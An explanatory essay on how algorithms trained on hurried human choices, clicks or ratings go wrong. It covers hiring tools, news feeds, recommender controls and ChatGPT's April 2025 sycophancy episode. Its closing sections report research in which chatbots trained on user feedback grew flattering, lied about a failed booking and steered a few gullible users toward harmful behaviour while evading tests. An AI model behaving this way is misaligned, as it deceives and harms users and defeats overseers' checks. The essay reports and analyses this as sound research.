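None of this shows that Amazon's recruiters preferred men. Goodman's article for the American Civil Liberties Union, *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, explains that a tool that looks for résumés like those in its training data is almost certain to reproduce the existing workforce. A shortage of women in the data is enough to make such a tool mark women down. If Amazon's tool had instead compared the applicants the company hired with those it rejected, it would have learned the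 same pattern only if women had been hired at a lower rate. The tool may therefore have inferred a preference that nobody at the company had.

Besides being biased, the tool often recommended unqualified people, and its results were almost random. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

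### Newer hiring systems

The largest legal test of such software is *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit against a company whose products screen applicants for thousands of employers. Derek Mobley sued in 2023. He says that employers using the software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), he and the other plaintiffs allege that the tools rely on biased training data or copy employers' past discrimination.

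Workday says its technology looks only at job qualifications, not traits such as race, age or disability. Amazon's experience suggests that ignoring those traits may not be enough. In June 2026 the judge let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in their employment history (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026).

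More than 15,000 people have joined the part of the case about age discrimination. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up this group, arguing that there is no evidence its AI scored them. It also opposed wider class actions, saying the three features at issue came from two companies, learned from different data and work differently for each customer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminates, so the plaintiffs' claims are still allegations and don't show how common the problem is.

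Some newer tools use language models, which learn from huge amounts of general text instead of one company's résumés, so their biases may differ from those of the company's past recruiters. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had several leading models of the time choose candidates to interview. Instructions not to discriminate seemed to work in simple tests, but they failed once the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture and a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favor of Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Neutralizing the models' internal representations of race and gender worked better.

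### A model of hurried prejudice

Recruiters may have thought hard about the decisions that hiring software copies, but people click on posts in a feed much more hastily. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) argue in *Automating Automaticity* that people show more prejudice when they choose quickly, so algorithms trained on quick choices will be more biased. They focus on favoritism toward a person's own group, such as people of the same race or religion.

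In their model, *u* is how much a user would want to see a post on careful consideration. The value of *g* is 1 if its author belongs to an out-group and 0 otherwise, and *b* measures bias, which is larger when people choose fast. The probability of a click is

P(click) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*u*(1 − *bg*))).

Take three posts that the user would want equally, with *u* = 2.

| Author and setting | *b* | *u*(1 − *bg*) | Probability of a click |
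|---|---|---|---|
| Own group | any | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| Out-group, slow choice | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.86 |
| Out-group, fast choice | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.77 |

An algorithm that ranks by fast clicks would put the out-group post below any own-group post with *u* above 1.2, including many that the user wants less. The formula makes sense only when *u* is positive, because when the user doesn't want the out-group post and *u* is negative, prejudice would make a click on it more likely. If *u* were −2, a bias of 0.4 would raise the probability of a click from 0.12 to 0.23.

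Ranking can make the problem worse by spreading bias from some users to others. Nobody has clicked on a new post yet, so the algorithm has to predict its click rate from the average for similar posts. Suppose half of a platform's users have a *b* of 0.4, the other half have no bias, and all of them would want a type of out-group post at *u* = 2. The average click rate for these posts is about 0.82. If the algorithm predicts this rate for everyone, it will show the unbiased users own-group posts with *u* = 1.6 first, although they would rather see the out-group posts.

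Averaging can also magnify a small bias. The click rates of individual posts vary for reasons the algorithm can't observe, such as how funny a joke is. Its predictions leave out this variation but keep the average difference between the groups, so that difference decides more of the comparisons between posts. In one simulation, Agan and colleagues gave own-group posts an advantage of one percentage point. With their settings, a random own-group post has a higher actual click rate than a random out-group post about 56% of the time, but a higher predicted rate 76% of the time if the algorithm knows the averages exactly.

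### Choosing films in a hurry

Agan and colleagues tested the effect of haste by asking 981 Americans to choose four films from a list, promising them a link to watch one. Each film came with a real review and a randomly assigned recommender's name that suggested a race and gender. Some participants had 15 minutes and read that this was plenty. Others had 5 minutes, read that this was not much, and watched a clock count down in milliseconds, which one of them described as stressful.

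Participants with plenty of time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender was from their own group, compared with a base rate of 17.8%. Among rushed participants, the difference was 3.1 points. The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones, and applied both to the same set of other participants. On average, the algorithm trained on rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than out-group ones, while the algorithm trained on unhurried choices ranked them about one place higher.

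A second experiment, with 753 white men, supports the theory less well. Rushed participants preferred own-group recommenders by 0.5 points and unhurried participants by 0.8, but neither figure was statistically significant. The algorithms trained on these choices were still biased, by 3.3 places for the rushed data and 1.9 for the unhurried data.

Agan and colleagues interpret this as evidence that an algorithm can reveal a bias too small to detect in the choices themselves, since averaging removes much of the noise. But an algorithm can also learn a chance difference in its training data and apply it to every film, which would bias its ranking even if the people were unbiased. That may have happened here, because the rushed choices showed no more bias than the unhurried ones but produced the more biased ranking. In either case, people whose recommendations are ranked near the bottom lose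 out.

The researchers have since planned a larger test, which they describe in a trial registration also called *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, 2025). It consists of two experiments with 1,600 white men each. Rushed participants get 5 minutes in one experiment and 1 minute in the other. The team explains that it does not know how fast people have to go before they choose automatically.

A biased ranking can also change what people choose next. In a third experiment, again with white men, everyone chose in a hurry, but some saw the films in random order and others saw them ranked by an algorithm based on earlier rushed choices. The preference for own-group recommenders was 0.8 points with the random order and 4.3 with the algorithm's ranking. Agan and colleagues call this a double penalty, since out-group recommendations are harder to find and less likely to appeal to a biased user. If the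 platform trained its next algorithm on these choices, the training data would be more biased than before.

### Facebook in the United States and India

Agan and colleagues then compared two Facebook algorithms. News Feed ranks friends' posts, and People You May Know suggests new friends. In a survey of 300 users, people reported putting more thought and effort into choosing friends than into reacting to posts.

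For the American audit, 662 Facebook users shared their screens over Zoom. Research assistants recorded the order of the first 60 posts in each feed and the apparent race of the people who wrote them. Users rated each person's post from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to"). Among posts that users said they wanted equally, News Feed ranked those by people of the user's own race 1.19 places higher on average. A rating one standard deviation higher raised a post by 1.69 places, so sharing the user's race had about 70% as large an effect.

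The researchers found no such bias in friend suggestions, and their estimate was precise enough to rule out an own-race advantage of more than about 0.2 places. They repeated the audit with 200 users in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims. News Feed placed posts by people of the user's own religion 1.11 places higher. The researchers again detected no bias in friend suggestions, but the sample was too small to rule out an own-religion advantage of up to 0.84 places.

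The theory predicts this pattern, but haste is not the only possible explanation. The two algorithms do different jobs, and outsiders can't see how either works. News Feed may also favor close friends, who are more often of the user's own race. Agan and colleagues found the same bias when they looked only at posts from people outside the user's family, but that doesn't rule out an effect of close friendship. The audits also used different questions. For friend suggestions, participants rated how familiar each person was, not how much they wanted that person as a friend, so the absence of bias there is harder to interpret.

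### Whether users were hiding their prejudice

Participants gave almost the same ratings to posts by people of their own race and of other races. Perhaps they did prefer posts from their own group, and News Feed had correctly learned a preference they wouldn't tell an interviewer about. The algorithm would then be a better guide to what they wanted than their answers, even if the result was unattractive.

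Agan and colleagues reply that participants did not know the study was about race. When the researchers asked 50 of them what they thought its purpose was, nobody mentioned race or bias. To hide a preference, a participant would also have had to keep count of her ratings for each group across up to 60 posts. And if people disguised their prejudice when rating posts, they should have done so for friend suggestions too, where the researchers found no bias.

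The first reply is fairly convincing. The second is less convincing, because a person could hide her prejudice without counting anything, just by being a little generous to posts from friends of other races. The third is weak because people have little reason to disguise how familiar someone is. So some participants may have hidden a prejudice, perhaps even from themselves, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

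Even if they did, the platform shouldn't necessarily act on it. A reader who clicks on gossip mainly affects herself. But when News Feed puts a Black user's posts lower in her white friends' feeds, she loses some of their attention because of choices she had no part in. This is clearer in hiring, where a recruiter's preference for men, even if sincere and carefully considered, gives an employer no right to reject women. Other people's claims can settle what a system should do even when nobody can tell which of the user's preferences is real.

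### What to train on instead

One remedy is for systems to learn from slower decisions. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes software that predicts the diagnoses radiologists make in the moment, although its designers hope for their reflective judgments. Agan and colleagues suggest ways to correct for such a difference. For example, a platform could survey a small sample of users, as Meta does for short videos, but train a model to predict where clicks differ from the survey answers and adjust everyone's ranking accordingly. The platform would not have to define the groups in advance.

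Alternatively, it could compare a quick behavior, such as pausing over a post, with a slower one, such as commenting on it, and extrapolate to what people would do without any haste. This requires an assumption about how much bias remains in the slower behavior. Suppose that for an out-group post, *u*(1 − *b*) is 1.2 for the quick behavior and 1.8 for the slow one. The user's real interest could be 2, with biases of 0.4 and 0.1, or it could equally be 2.4, with biases of 0.5 and 0.25. Comments may also be a poor choice of slow behavior, since people on X often seem to reply to posts they object to.

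More time wouldn't have fixed Amazon's tool if the cause was a shortage of women's résumés. Nor would it help with a recruiter who, like Huckleberry Finn, reasons carefully from bad principles. In *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) propose using algorithms as thought partners to help people work out what they think on reflection. Such a program might show a recruiter that she has been rejecting women with the same qualifications as the men she interviews, but this would help only if she cared.

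Another remedy is to train on how things turned out instead of on what the decision-makers did. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) did this for bail in New York City, where judges decide whether defendants await trial at home or in jail. The algorithm learned from what released defendants did next, such as failing to appear in court. In a simulation, following its recommendations could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. It could achieve gains like these while also reducing racial disparities in who went to jail.

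The researchers also trained a model only to predict the judges' decisions, and even this model did better than the judges. Judges are inconsistent, perhaps because of their mood or a defendant's appearance, and a model that averages over many cases removes much of this inconsistency. Judges also have information about a defendant that the model lacks, but their inconsistency outweighed that advantage. This is the best argument for learning from human decisions even when they are flawed. However, averaging doesn't remove a prejudice that most of the decision-makers share.

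Outcomes are harder to use in hiring. An employer never learns how well the people she rejected would have done, and if she has hired few women, she has little evidence of how women perform in the job. The bail researchers had a similar problem with defendants whom judges had jailed, and dealt with it partly by comparing strict judges with lenient ones who saw similar cases. A company may have no such comparison. It may also measure success by a manager's ratings, which can reflect the same prejudice as the original hiring decision.

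### Auditing against a declared standard

An algorithm is easier to test for bias than a person. An auditor can submit the same résumé to an algorithm thousands of times under different names, but a recruiter would soon notice the repetition. Amazon found the problem in its hiring tool within about a year. A company with hundreds of recruiters might never discover a similar pattern in their decisions, and would find it harder to correct if it did.

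The auditor needs a standard to test against, and the obvious ones can conflict. A tool may give identical résumés the same score regardless of the applicant's name, but lower every applicant's score for a gap in employment, and so reject more people who have been ill. This tool passes a test of equal treatment but may fail a test of *disparate impact*, which measures whether a procedure disproportionately excludes a protected group, regardless of intent. In April 2025, an executive order directed US federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases lower priority (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

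Agan and colleagues' audit of News Feed used what users said they wanted as its standard. This worked because users' ratings hardly differed by race. It would not work for every kind of bias, since the simulated feed built from Twitter users' answers favored their own political side. A platform that wants to treat groups fairly has to state that as a separate aim, because it can't count on users' ratings to produce fair treatment.

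Audits also depend on enforcement. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and to notify candidates. Mills reports that in December 2025 the state comptroller found the city's enforcement ineffective, citing misrouted complaints and superficial reviews of companies' published audits. In Connecticut, since October 1, 2026, an employer cannot defend itself against a discrimination claim by saying it used an automated tool. The state's human rights commission may consider anti-bias testing, but passing a test does not protect the employer from liability.

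## A news recommender trained on what readers ideally want

Hiring tools have to meet legal standards, but a news app that shows a reader more gossip than she would like breaks no rule. Any standard for what it shows her has to come from her. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, built a recommender meant to follow what readers ideally want to read and tested it against one meant to follow what they are drawn to read.

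The researchers began with a training study of 898 people, who each looked at 52 social media posts of news articles. Participants rated each article on a 100-point scale for how much they *actually* wanted to read it and how much they would *ideally* want to. They also rated how likely they were to read it now and to save it for later. The researchers then picked ten articles with large gaps between the "actual" and "ideal" answers. For each of these, they trained one model to predict a person's "actual" answer and another to predict the "ideal" answer, using only that person's read-now and save-for-later ratings of the other 42 articles.

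In the main experiment, 6,488 new people rated those 42 articles. The models predicted what each person ideally wanted to read, so participants were not asked. Each person was then randomly assigned to receive one of three recommendations: the article with the highest predicted "actual" score, the one with the highest predicted "ideal" score, or any of the ten at random. Both kinds of personalized recommendation beat the random one on every measure.

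The two models often picked the same article for a person, so the main comparison covers only the 2,504 people in the "actual" and "ideal" groups for whom they picked different ones. For example, the "ideal" model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the "actual" model was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. The figures are averages on a 7-point scale, except in the first and last rows.

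| Response | "Actual" recommendation | "Ideal" recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

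In the first row, participants chose between the recommended article and one the researchers would pick at random from the ten. They could not choose to read nothing. Of the people offered the article they were predicted to most want to read, ideally, 60% chose the random pick. Everyone then read the recommended article, whatever they had chosen, so that the later ratings would include people who would normally have skipped it.

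### How much one article can show

The experiment compares two kinds of answers people gave. The "actual" model learned from what they said they wanted to read, not from what they opened, so a recommender trained on real clicks might match people's ideals better or worse than this one did.

Asking what people would "ideally" read also encourages respectable answers, and the question about feeling better off is similar to the one used to train the model. Someone who thinks responsible adults read about personal finance will probably say she would ideally read the article, and later that it did her good, whether or not she ever acts on the tips. But participants readily admitted to enjoying these articles less, so they weren't just praising whatever sounded respectable. The willingness-to-pay result adds little evidence, since the question was hypothetical and the difference was 35 cents.

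Khambatta and colleagues hope that such systems could nudge each person toward her own ideals, without a designer deciding what is best for everyone. Their accuracy tests support this only modestly. In the training group, the articles that the "ideal" model picked for each person received an average "ideal" rating of 68.3. The single article with the highest average "ideal" rating scored 65.1, so an editor who recommended it to everyone would have done nearly as well. Personalization helped the "actual" recommendations about twice as much, raising the average rating from 52.5 to 59.1. People's ideals may be more alike than their actual preferences, which would fit the suspicion that people give respectable answers, or their ideals may just be harder to predict.

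A real news app also can't make anyone read an article. If only the people who choose to read it benefit, the "ideal" recommendation has to do each of them 1.3 times as much good to make up for the readers it loses (52 divided by 40). Counting the bottom of the 7-point scale as no benefit at all, the ratings for feeling better off give

"ideal": 0.40 × (3.91 − 1) = 1.16

"actual": 0.52 × (3.20 − 1) = 1.14,

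which is practically a tie. The same calculation for time well spent favors the "actual" recommendation, by 1.49 to 1.30. This is crude, because the bottom of the scale may not mean zero and people who skip one article usually read another. Still, much of the advantage of the "ideal" recommendations disappears if people don't read them.

None of this shows what would happen after a month of such recommendations. Readers might get used to better articles and open more of them, or get bored and leave. The platforms have more evidence on this, though most of it is private.

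### Predicting answers that most users never give

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on the workshop that Milli and colleagues cited, a one-day discussion among 18 people. Five of the seven participating platforms were already using surveys about particular posts or videos. Each survey reaches only a small fraction of users and posts, so several platforms predict the missing answers from users' behavior and the content of each post, much as Meta does for short videos.

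One platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers. That accounts for only 4% of the variation, so a prediction is nearly useless for judging a single post. But the predictions can still noticeably improve a platform's selection from thousands of posts. If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, the 1% of posts with the highest predictions would get real ratings about 0.53 standard deviations above average. Several platforms found, however, that the same model performed differently for different users and subjects, such as cats and politics.

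Survey answers are scarcer than clicks, but they can represent a wider range of users. On many platforms, a small minority of users produces most of the engagement, and some of them try to manipulate the ranking. A survey of randomly chosen users also includes the others, if they are willing to answer.

The answers depend heavily on the wording. People respond differently to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" Most also give a 4 or a 5 on any five-point scale, so YouTube offered mostly superlatives, up to "absolutely outstanding". Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can try different questions until it finds an innocuous one that justifies a controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the "good for the world" question because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Demoting misinformation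 may be a good policy, but a company that picks its question this way is using people's answers to defend a decision it has already made.

### Whether people keep coming back

Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models was correlated with long-term retention (whether people keep using the service). Other survey models weren't, and Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this question. Meta has since reported that its survey model for short videos improved retention, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026).

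Two older tests suggest that short experiments can mislead. YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a comparison group. Facebook did roughly the reverse by removing some quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. Those users saw about 0.4% more posts after a month but were less active than other users after two years. Both companies used their own judgments of quality, not what each user said they wanted, so the tests are only indirect evidence about a feed built on people's ideals. But platforms typically decide whether to launch a change after a test of one or two weeks, and a test that short would have favored keeping the tabloid videos prominent.

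However, the workshop also found that few ranking changes had a detectable effect on users' satisfaction with a platform. Effects on general well-being were usually below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. Readers who feel better off after one good article may therefore not be much happier months later, although the platforms may never have tried a change as large as ranking entirely by people's ideals.

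### What young adults notice in their own feeds

The young Americans in Kim and colleagues' study also described their own feeds. One had liked a conspiracy theory post and then received a flood of similar ones. Another complained that the platform pushed popular posts they didn't necessarily want. The participants most satisfied with their feeds tended to believe they controlled them, but people may also feel in control because they like what they see.

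In interviews, participants then arranged up to 15 real posts into an ideal feed for an invented person. These feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement less than random selections did. They contained about as much political variety as the engagement ranking, whereas the feed that Milli and colleagues simulated from Twitter users' answers dropped posts by the reader's political opponents. The task may explain the difference, because Kim and colleagues supplied a deliberately balanced set of posts, and it is easier to choose balance for an invented person than to want it for oneself.

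Two participants wanted a trustworthy, educational feed but didn't know which outlets were reliable, and ended up with something close to the engagement ranking. A platform that asked them to rate individual posts would have misjudged what they wanted. It would have done better to ask what they valued and judge the sources itself, though that would give it a good deal of power over what counts as trustworthy.

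### Controls that few people use

Platforms also let users state their preferences with buttons and settings. Other than to follow accounts, no more than a few percent of users used these controls on most platforms in the workshop. Cunningham and colleagues quote an internal Meta document about the option to hide the number of likes on posts. Only 0.72% of people hid the counts when they had to opt in, but when the counts were hidden by default, 35% left them hidden. As with pensions, neither figure shows how many people want like counts.

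Facebook introduced "Show more" and "Show less" buttons in 2022 and has since renamed them "Interested" and "Not interested". Thurrott's *Facebook Gives Users More Control Over Their Newsfeed* reported that pressing one changed a post's ranking score only temporarily. Meta also uses a model to estimate how likely a user is to choose "Interested" if she sees the buttons, based partly on the posts she has reshared, according to its *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*. If she reshares an article to mock it, the system may count that as a sign of what she would say she wants.

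Some people at the workshop thought generative AI could make controls more useful, since what users want is too varied for a menu. They also doubted that people who rarely press a button would write whole sentences. Facebook began accepting written requests through a chatbot in October 2026 (Hutchinson, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, 2026), so it is now finding out whether people will write them.

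*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi et al., 2026), a paper from Meta, describes the system that turns such requests into recommendations on Facebook and Instagram. A language model uses a user's recent activity to propose interests, such as "reality TV". The system keeps the interests that have enough support in her past activity and shows her a list of some of them. If she adds "painting", it searches for painting videos, temporarily raises their rank and may reserve places for them near the top of her feed. It also counts how many painting videos she has recently seen, so that they don't crowd out everything else.

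The requests change what people see. On average, Instagram users got a matching video on the same day for 79.6% of the interests they had just added. Some of these videos would have appeared anyway, but when Meta switched off all the special steps for a random group of users, same-day delivery fell by 33.5 percentage points.

Meta also asked 393 users to check the interests it had inferred for them, and they rated about 88.5% as accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% were things they had watched without being interested in them, or about 5% of all the inferred interests. This suggests that a well-filtered record of behavior identifies people's interests fairly well. But Meta asked users whether each interest was accurate, not whether they wanted more of it. The woman with the news app could truthfully confirm that she is interested in gossip and still wish to see less of it.

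Instagram users' reactions to videos they had asked for resemble Khambatta and colleagues' results. They liked 11.55% of the videos that matched an interest they had declared, compared with 9.90% of their other recommendations, but they spent 10% less time on each one and were slightly more likely to skip it within three seconds. Meta did not randomize this comparison, and the requested videos may have been shorter or less well chosen. If neither explains the difference in viewing time, a system that ranked videos by viewing time would tend to place the ones people had asked for below the others.

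### When later clicks contradict a request

Suppose a user removes reality TV from her list and a week later watches three clips of it. Guo and colleagues explain that the system stores her removal separately and gives it precedence over anything it infers later, so reality TV can't return to her list unless she puts it back. It can still appear in her feed, because her viewing helps train the ordinary recommender and the filter for removed topics misses some videos. In a randomized test, the share of removed interests that reappeared was 11.8% lower on the same day and 24.0% lower after four weeks when the system also demoted similar videos. The paper gives only these relative reductions, so outsiders can't tell how often a removed topic still appears.

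An interest she adds stays on her list, but the extra weight it gets in the ranking is temporary. After an initial period, it also needs enough recent views to qualify for a fresh supply of videos. Her behavior therefore gradually regains much of its influence over the feed. If she scrolls past every painting video, "painting" may stay on her list but have little effect on what she sees.

This seems reasonable for additions, since someone who asks for painting videos and never watches one may have been describing the person she would like to be. It is a worse rule for removals. Trattner imagines someone who reads everything about an illness for two weeks while a friend awaits test results. The friend turns out to be fine, but the feed keeps returning to the illness. If she asks the recommender to stop and then opens one more alarming headline, she probably hasn't changed her mind. A gambler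 who has removed betting videos and then watches one has done what she was trying to prevent. If the recommender ignored these clicks, both people might miss some items they would now welcome, but they could still search for them.

Removals shouldn't necessarily be permanent either. According to PPC Land, Meta suggests that people use requests to Threads for purposes such as seeing fewer posts about a television show they haven't watched yet. The three-day limit on requests suits those uses but would be useless to the gambler. Users could choose how long a removal lasts, and Trattner wants tests of whether excluded topics come back before that time is up. When someone's clicks keep contradicting a request, the app could also ask her whether she still wants it, preferably when she isn't in the middle of a video.

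## The ChatGPT update of April 2025: learning from users' ratings

Developers can train chatbots on what people like, as they do recommenders, although a chatbot writes new replies instead of picking from existing posts. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company withdrew it within days because it flattered people excessively. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, an AI's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

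### Training from human feedback

A language model first learns to predict text, which doesn't teach it which of two replies a person would find more useful. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), an influential OpenAI paper, describes a way to add this. Labelers ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt, and the researchers used the resulting comparisons to train a *reward model*, which predicts how people would rate a reply. It gives each reply a score *r*, and the probability that a rater prefers reply a to reply b is

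P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(a) − *r*(b)))).

Two replies with equal scores each win half the time. A reply that leads by 1 wins 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 raises that to 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual way to fit the scores, which is to minimize the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the rater's actual choice. Developers then train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

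The formula ignores why a rater preferred a reply. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what happens when one of the reasons is flattery. In their idealized version of the training, the chance of each reply grows in proportion to exp(*βr*), where *r* is the reply's score and *β* is how strongly the training favors high scores. Suppose raters choose a flattering reply over a candid one 60% of the time. The flattering reply then scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the original model flattered people in 20% of its replies, the trained one would do so in about 65% of them when *β* is 5, and in about 94% when *β* is 10.

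The increase is small if the original model almost never flatters, because this kind of training strengthens tendencies the model already has. Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that reward models often scored agreement higher than correction, and that this changed the trained model's behavior in every setup they tested.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the chatbot's standing instructions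 late on April 27. On April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including changes to the chatbot's memory, had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

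An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A user asks for an opinion on her business plan, which has a serious flaw. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on predicted user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The main reward has a weight of 1 and the predicted ratings a weight of *w*.

| Reply | Main reward | User ratings | Total | At *w* = 0.3 | At *w* = 0.4 | At *w* = 0.5 |
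|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 + 0.4*w* | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 + 0.9*w* | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.05 |

The flattering reply wins once *w* is above 0.4, when the main reward still has more than twice the weight of the ratings.

OpenAI also said that each of its changes had looked beneficial individually. In the example, let *w* be 0.3, so that the candid reply wins. Suppose an unrelated change then lowers the candid reply's main score from 0.8 to 0.7. Without the ratings, the candid reply would still win, by 0.7 to 0.6, but with both changes it loses, by 0.82 to 0.87. Engineers who tested each change separately would have found no problem.

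Meta ran an experiment of this kind on its own chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when a user would react to a reply with a heart, which happens to about 0.1% of messages. They gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, then compared three versions of the chatbot with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on the predicted hearts. In a test with real users, the version with a weight of 0.1 received 9.7% more hearts than the version with 0, and the version with 0.3 received 28% more. Both scored lower than the version with 0 on helpfulness and safety, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight.

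The replies also became more bubbly. People often use a heart to end a conversation warmly, so too much training on hearts taught the model to close its replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The heart model also gave lower scores to some appropriate refusals, because people rarely send a heart after being refused.

### Tests that users passed and testers doubted

Before releasing an update, OpenAI gives it to a small number of users and compares their ratings and usage with those of other users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the April update, known inside the company as HH, was the standout among several candidates. Four employees told them that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

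OpenAI acknowledged that some expert testers on its staff, who had spent time talking to the model, thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, and that the company released the update anyway because users had liked it. Its release process had no test for sycophancy.

The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, where some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told The New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's manner had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

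### What a thumbs-up leaves out

Thumbs-ups are stated preferences, but they failed here much as clicks do in a feed. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. People rate a reply quickly, usually before acting on it. The user with the business plan can rate the chatbot's encouragement today, but she won't know whether it was justified until she has tried to find customers.

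People also rate replies one at a time. A user may enjoy a compliment on one plan, but if everything she writes gets one, she can tell that the compliments mean nothing. This may be why HH did well in the tests and then drew immediate complaints, although the loudest complaints may have come from different people than those who had liked it.

OpenAI would have made the same mistake if it had gone by users' behavior instead, because users of HH also returned more often. The useful warning came from employees who had talked to the chatbot at length and were judging it against a description of how it should behave. But a company that always trusted its employees' taste over its users' ratings would sometimes be wrong too.

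Waiting longer before asking for a rating would help only if the user eventually finds out what was wrong with the reply. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied cases where the user may never find out. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from language models simulating users.

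In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error. After training, it often lied that it had made the booking, or tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether she really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Thinking longer about her rating would not have helped her get it right, because she could not see the error.

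In another setting, users told the chatbot about temptations such as drugs or theft. Only 2% of the users would reward it for encouraging them to give in. The model learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, but gave everyone else proper advice. It did this even when the descriptions did not say that the users were gullible. An average rating or a check of randomly chosen conversations could easily miss harm targeted at so few users.

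Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change. Mixing in ordinary safety training data did little to stop it, even when that made up three quarters of the data. Williams and colleagues also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking case, this stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead.

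No real people took part in these experiments. The researchers built some of the simulated users to reward bad advice, and they describe one of their settings as unrealistic. The results are therefore good evidence of what training can do with exploitable ratings, but they don't show how many people give such ratings.

### What flattering advice does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looked at real people's reactions. The researchers first tested 11 leading models of the time and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are to blame for a quarrel. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

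In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 Americans each discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers set up one chatbot to validate what the participant had done and another to disapprove of it. The figures are differences on a 7-point scale, except in the last two rows.

| Participants' response | Validating chatbot compared with disapproving one |
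|---|---|
| Felt they had been in the right | +1.04 |
| Willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the replies | about 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again | 13% higher |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received validation apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. People who had been validated often described the chatbot as objective or fair.

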